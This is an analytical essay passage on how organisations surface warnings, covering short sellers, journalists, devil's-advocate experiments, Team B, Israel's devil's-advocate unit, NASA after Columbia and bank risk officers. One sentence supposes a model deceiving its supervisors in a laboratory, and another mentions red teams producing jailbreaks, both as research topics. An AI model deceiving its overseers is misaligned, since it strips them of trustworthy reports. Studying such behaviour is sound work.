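Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of what their client wins, commonly about a third, and get nothing if they lose. A court decides whether the claim is sound, unless the defendant settles first. But lawyers need a client who has already suffered harm. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, law firms first exposed only 3% of the frauds, because they tend to sue after bad news has lowered the share price. They are more useful for getting information from a company once a case begins. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in a lawsuit that the committee had delayed models, and the public learned of the delays only because of that testimony.

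Short sellers can act earlier. They borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. When somebody exposed one of the frauds in the sample, the company's shares fell by about 20% on average, so a short seller with a $10 million bet would have made about $2 million. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou examined companies that the SEC later accused of misstating their accounts. Bets against these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, especially in severe cases, and the misstatements tended to be discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. The study doesn't show how often short sellers attack honest companies. Short sellers can also profit from a false accusation if enough investors believe it for long enough.

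Outsiders can't easily bet against an AI company before it lists its shares. Even after a listing, neither short sellers nor staff who own shares would have much financial reason to expose a danger that hardly affected the share price.

Journalists earn reputation instead of money. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 in similar jobs. Within a year, 18% of the first group had been promoted and none demoted, while 10% of the others had been promoted and 12% demoted. Journalists exposed 13% of the frauds, but 24% when the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, so they seem to concentrate on the biggest scandals. It is much harder to persuade an editor to run a story about a technical flaw at an obscure company, however dangerous the flaw is. An editor, and sometimes a libel lawyer, also checks each story before it appears.

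Academics have the most freedom to report dangers that haven't harmed anyone. A researcher who gets a model to deceive its supervisors in a laboratory can publish the result, and other researchers can check it if they have access to the model. But journals favour striking results, which also help researchers' careers. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments and found that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing. If AI research works the same way, someone who spends six months failing to break a safeguard will struggle to publish that result, and readers who judge the safeguard by the published attacks will think it weaker than it is.

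## Appointing someone to argue the worst case

Short sellers and bounty hunters look for bad news because they make money when they find it. An organisation can also give a person or unit the job of arguing the worst case, whatever they believe. The Catholic Church began doing this in 1587, when it created a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood.

An appointed dissenter risks little by giving a warning. In the toy model, *C* falls towards zero because colleagues know that objecting is part of the job. *F* falls too, because few people blame a devil's advocate for a false alarm. If both reach zero, so does the reporting threshold, and the dissenter loses nothing by objecting to everything.

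Suppose 100 proposals reach a committee and five of them are dangerous. A dissenter who has to oppose every proposal is right 5% of the time, so the committee learns nothing from the objection itself. A colleague who objects to four of the dangerous proposals and eight of the safe ones is right a third of the time. The appointed dissenter can help only by making good arguments, and only if the committee listens to them.

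### Experiments on appointed and sincere dissenters

In an influential experiment published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan asked groups of business students to analyse a company's problems and recommend a strategy. In some groups, half the members wrote recommendations and listed the assumptions behind them. The other half attacked both without offering an alternative, and the group revised the plan until everyone could accept it. Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also propose a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The rest discussed the case until they reached a consensus.

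In the 1986 experiment, judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations and assumptions lowest. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse among 25 groups working on a planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Members of the 1986 consensus groups were also more satisfied and keener to keep working together, so arguing seems to reduce goodwill somewhat even when an experimenter has ordered it.

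Structured argument may work by making better use of what each member knows. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average of what its members had produced alone. The groups that argued did significantly better than that average, and the consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs. The groups that argued again made better decisions.

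Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory research in a 1990 meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. According to Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, the usual alternative in this research was advice from an expert whom nobody challenged. So the studies give fairly good evidence that an appointed critic is better than none.

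Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an appointed critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received were scripted. In some groups, a supposed colleague argued for a much larger award because she believed in it. In others, she used the same words after the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate.

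Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position.

The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether knowing what the devil's advocate really believed would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In one version the group didn't know the advocate's own view, in another they knew she disagreed with her assigned argument, and in a third they knew she believed it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only groups with a sincere dissenter, whom the experimenter had not asked to play a part, produced more and better ones, so assigning the role removed the benefit even when the advocate believed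 her argument.

Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with a role-player because they can't change her mind. They can also infer that a colleague who objects unasked means what she says, because she risks annoying everyone, but they can't infer this about someone assigned to object. The penalty *C* that discourages warnings therefore also makes the warnings that do arrive more believable. The role-player may not try very hard either. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, points out that she has little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument.

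These results are compatible with Schwenk's finding that an appointed critic is better than none. Nemeth's work suggests that a sincere critic is better still. But her experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and did not test whether the groups judged a risk correctly. Her dissenters also read from a script, so they couldn't respond to a good counterargument, which is much of what a skilled advocate does.

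A devil's advocate may be most useful where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Groups were less prone to put more money into a losing option if their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps a member who already had doubts felt allowed to keep raising them when playing that role.

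An appointed critic who can demonstrate a problem avoids most of the skepticism people have toward someone assigned to argue a position. When a red team at an AI company produces a working jailbreak, it doesn't matter whether anyone on the team believes the model is dangerous. But most worst-case arguments are about events that nobody can reproduce in a meeting.

### Team B and the Soviet threat

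In 1976 the CIA invited sincere dissenters to compete with its own analysts. A board of presidential advisers had asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. William Colby, then head of the CIA, had refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Sixteen outside experts received the highly classified data behind the CIA's annual estimates. Separate panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and the Soviet leaders' strategy and objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the strategy panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

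The organisers of Team B chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. The members believed what they wrote and had the evidence, but they were badly wrong on several points that later evidence could settle. They expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but only 235 were in service by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. They also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding and predicted that it would pay for a rapid military build-up, when its growth was slowing.

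Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse than a bad forecast because it counted missing evidence as a sign of danger, which meant no observation could lower its estimate. Its report, which the CIA later released as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), considered whether the Soviets could detect American submarines without using sound. The panel had no evidence of a working system, found this absence hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

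The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, who concluded after the records became public that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong". An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency itself had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat in every year from 1974 to 1986, so moving towards Team B's higher estimates would have made its own less accurate.

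The exercise still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which introduces a reprint of parts of the report, argues that Team B identified bad habits that persist in American intelligence, such as looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation. Analysts who do that could miss a plan connecting several weapons. But a flaw in the CIA's method doesn't show whether its estimates were too low or too high, and Team B assumed they were too low.

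*The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode*, a later study by the Senate committee on intelligence, criticised the exercise for choosing panel members who represented only one segment of opinion. There was no panel of outsiders who thought the CIA was too gloomy. With a panel on each side, the CIA could at least have seen which of its judgements survived criticism from both.

Team B's members lost little by being wrong. Conservative campaigners welcomed the report, and Pipes joined the White House staff in 1981, three years before the target date of the Backfire forecast. The president might have hired him anyway for his knowledge of Russia. But in the toy model, the campaigners' admiration was a bonus *A*, which Team B received for raising the alarm, whether or not it was accurate.

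### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence branch was confident that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. After the war, the branch followed a commission of inquiry's advice and set up a permanent unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit is known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary".

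In September 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit disputed this four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7 and killed about 1,200 people, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent written notes on September 21 and 26, gave a speech at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and spoke to the chief of military intelligence at a regular weekly discussion on the 27th.

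He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. By his account, the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He gave this account in a letter that December, when every intelligence officer had a reason to claim they had been right, but many people had received the notes and could have contradicted him.

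The warning was good, but as reported it gave no date or method. A general who believed it might have raised the alert level without expecting thousands of men to break through the border fence. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own inquiries found that its main failure, at every level, was that it did not consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, did give a specific warning. Shortly before the attack, she emailed senior intelligence officers about Hamas's invasion plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," she wrote, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." She was a sincere dissenter with direct knowledge of the evidence, the kind Nemeth's experiments support using, but she was also very junior.

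The devil's-advocate unit had more formal access but little standing. It had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack. When an army cuts a critic's staff and rank, everyone else also learns how seriously to take the critic.

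Even a well-staffed unit might have failed. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that civilian leaders' worldviews and political priorities determine which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. If a government's policy depends on Hamas being deterred, a devil's advocate's warning about Hamas is also bad news about the policy. Nobody who received the September notes had to act on them or write down why they disagreed.

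### NASA's independent engineers

NASA gave its critics more power. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was still in orbit, but managers did not get them.

NASA already employed safety staff. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them better. They also depended for money on the shuttle programme, which had a launch schedule to keep.

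The board wanted an independent engineering authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International. The board also asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress, because it believed such reforms fade once flights resume.

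In August 2004 NASA named Admiral Walter Cantrell as its Independent Technical Authority, according to NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight. Senior engineers received warrants that gave them the final say on particular systems. NASA had also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency (NASA, 2004).

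An outside task group decided in 2005 that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But seven of the group's members added a statement criticizing NASA's leadership and the influence of the schedule. When Discovery flew that July, another large piece of foam came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped flights for a year.

The best test of the reform came before the next launch, in 2006. Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both declared the shuttle "no-go" because foam from one part of the tank could still cause serious damage. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had this refuge, so they didn't appeal, and the flight went well.

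Although the shuttle flew over the officials' objections, this was an improvement on 2003, when the engineers' doubts hadn't reached anyone who had to answer them. In 2006 the person in charge heard the objection before the launch, gave a reason for rejecting it, and took responsibility in public. Both objectors kept their jobs, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting head.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. That is weak evidence for the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was still 68%. Inspections in orbit and changes to the tank also made the later flights safer.

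The board that investigated the Columbia accident asked NASA to separate technical authority from responsibility for cost and schedule, because a person holding both has to weigh a warning against their own deadline. But the separation was hard to maintain, and in 2017 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the division building NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule had given some officials both jobs.

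### Risk officers in banks

Banking offers better statistics, because many banks had appointed someone to worry about large losses before the 2008 financial crisis tested them all. A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees risk across a whole bank. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

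They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether an independent member had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

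Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measure as a bank's average share-price fall on its worst 5% of trading days. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher had about 11% less tail risk.

Cautious banks may both avoid bad loans and hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not have prevented anything. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the years that followed, and did not strengthen it more than other banks. Some banks seem to keep their taste for risk even after a bad year.

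They tried to deal with the problem in three ways.

1. They compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, which removes any permanent difference in caution. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13% lower. For an average bank, that would reduce the fall on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.
2. A bank might become more cautious and hire a stronger risk officer at the same time. To get around this, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own change of mood can't have caused its competitors' reforms. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk.
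3. They allowed for a bank's past risk to influence both its current risk and its current risk management, and the association remained.

These tests make the objection less likely to be right, but they don't rule it out. The prediction from similar banks works only if whatever led those banks to strengthen their controls had no other effect on the bank in question. That may not hold, because banks of the same size face many of the same regulators and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain the results.

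The study also couldn't attribute the benefit to the risk officer alone. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a well-paid risk officer. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither the committee measure nor the risk officer measure had a significant effect on its own.

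The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. This allowed a cleaner test of whether these appointments reduce risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already complied, and also compared banks just above and just below each size limit. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that the officers increased it.

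The two studies may both be right. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer by 2008, under their broad definition, so having one can't explain why some banks did better than others. That officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of their observations. A law can more easily make a bank create the position than make traders listen to whoever fills it. However, the later study covers the years up to 2015, when no crisis on the scale of 2008 tested the new officers.

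Dodd-Frank required a bank's risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't check whether banks complied. They cite a more encouraging study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in which banks whose risk officers reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

Risk officers may also start to advocate taking risks. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that banks with chief risk officers bought more of the new, complex derivatives. The officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to provide it. Pernell and colleagues also suggest that other executives felt free to take more risks once someone else was responsible for caution.

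Ellul and Yerramilli found that shareholders of banks that scored higher on risk management earned better returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in ordinary years. A chief executive who weakens the risk officer during a boom may therefore not see the share price fall until a crisis.

### Which conditions mattered

| | Same evidence | Sincere belief | Direct line to the decision-maker | Power to delay | Record of past warnings |
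|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the head of the CIA | No | No |
| Israel's unit | Probably | Yes, by its head's account | Yes, in writing and in meetings | No | Written notes, but no published accuracy record |
| NASA's engineers in 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless NASA's head overruled them | Objections recorded, but not scored |
| Banks' risk officers | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies | Not measured |

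It seems useful for people arguing the worst case to have access to the evidence, believe what they argue and be able to reach decision-makers directly. But Team B had all three advantages and was wrong, while Israel's unit apparently had them and was ignored. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could hold up the launch until the head of the agency had dealt with their objection. OpenAI's board safety committee has a similar power to halt a release.

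Giving a dissenter too much power to delay a launch can discourage warnings. Suppose a dissenter would lose 20 points by missing a danger. If an objection holds up the launch for a week, the dissenter might lose 2 points if the alarm is false, plus 2 for annoying colleagues whether or not it is. Objecting is then worthwhile only if the danger is more than 18% likely (4/22). If the objection cancels the launch, those losses might be 15 and 10, which raises the threshold to 71% (25/35). A short delay that requires a senior person to reply in writing may therefore bring out more warnings than a veto would.

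Keeping a record of past warnings is the easiest of the five conditions to meet, but the one least often met. Such a record would have shown, at least by the mid-1980s, that Team B kept erring in one direction. It could also have helped Israel's unit, because a general who receives many contrary notes can't tell how seriously to take the latest one without knowing how often the earlier ones were right. Independent budget forecasters already keep records like this, so researchers could check whether Norway's 85% estimates held up.

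A dissenter's record is useful only if they attach a probability to each warning and say which warnings they believe and which they are giving because it is their job. If a dissenter gives 40 unrelated warnings and puts each at 10%, about four should come true. If none do, the dissenter is probably too pessimistic, because there is only a 1.5% chance of that happening when the estimates are accurate. If four do, the other 36 were false alarms, but there is still good reason to act on the next 10% warning when missing a real problem would be much worse than a delay.
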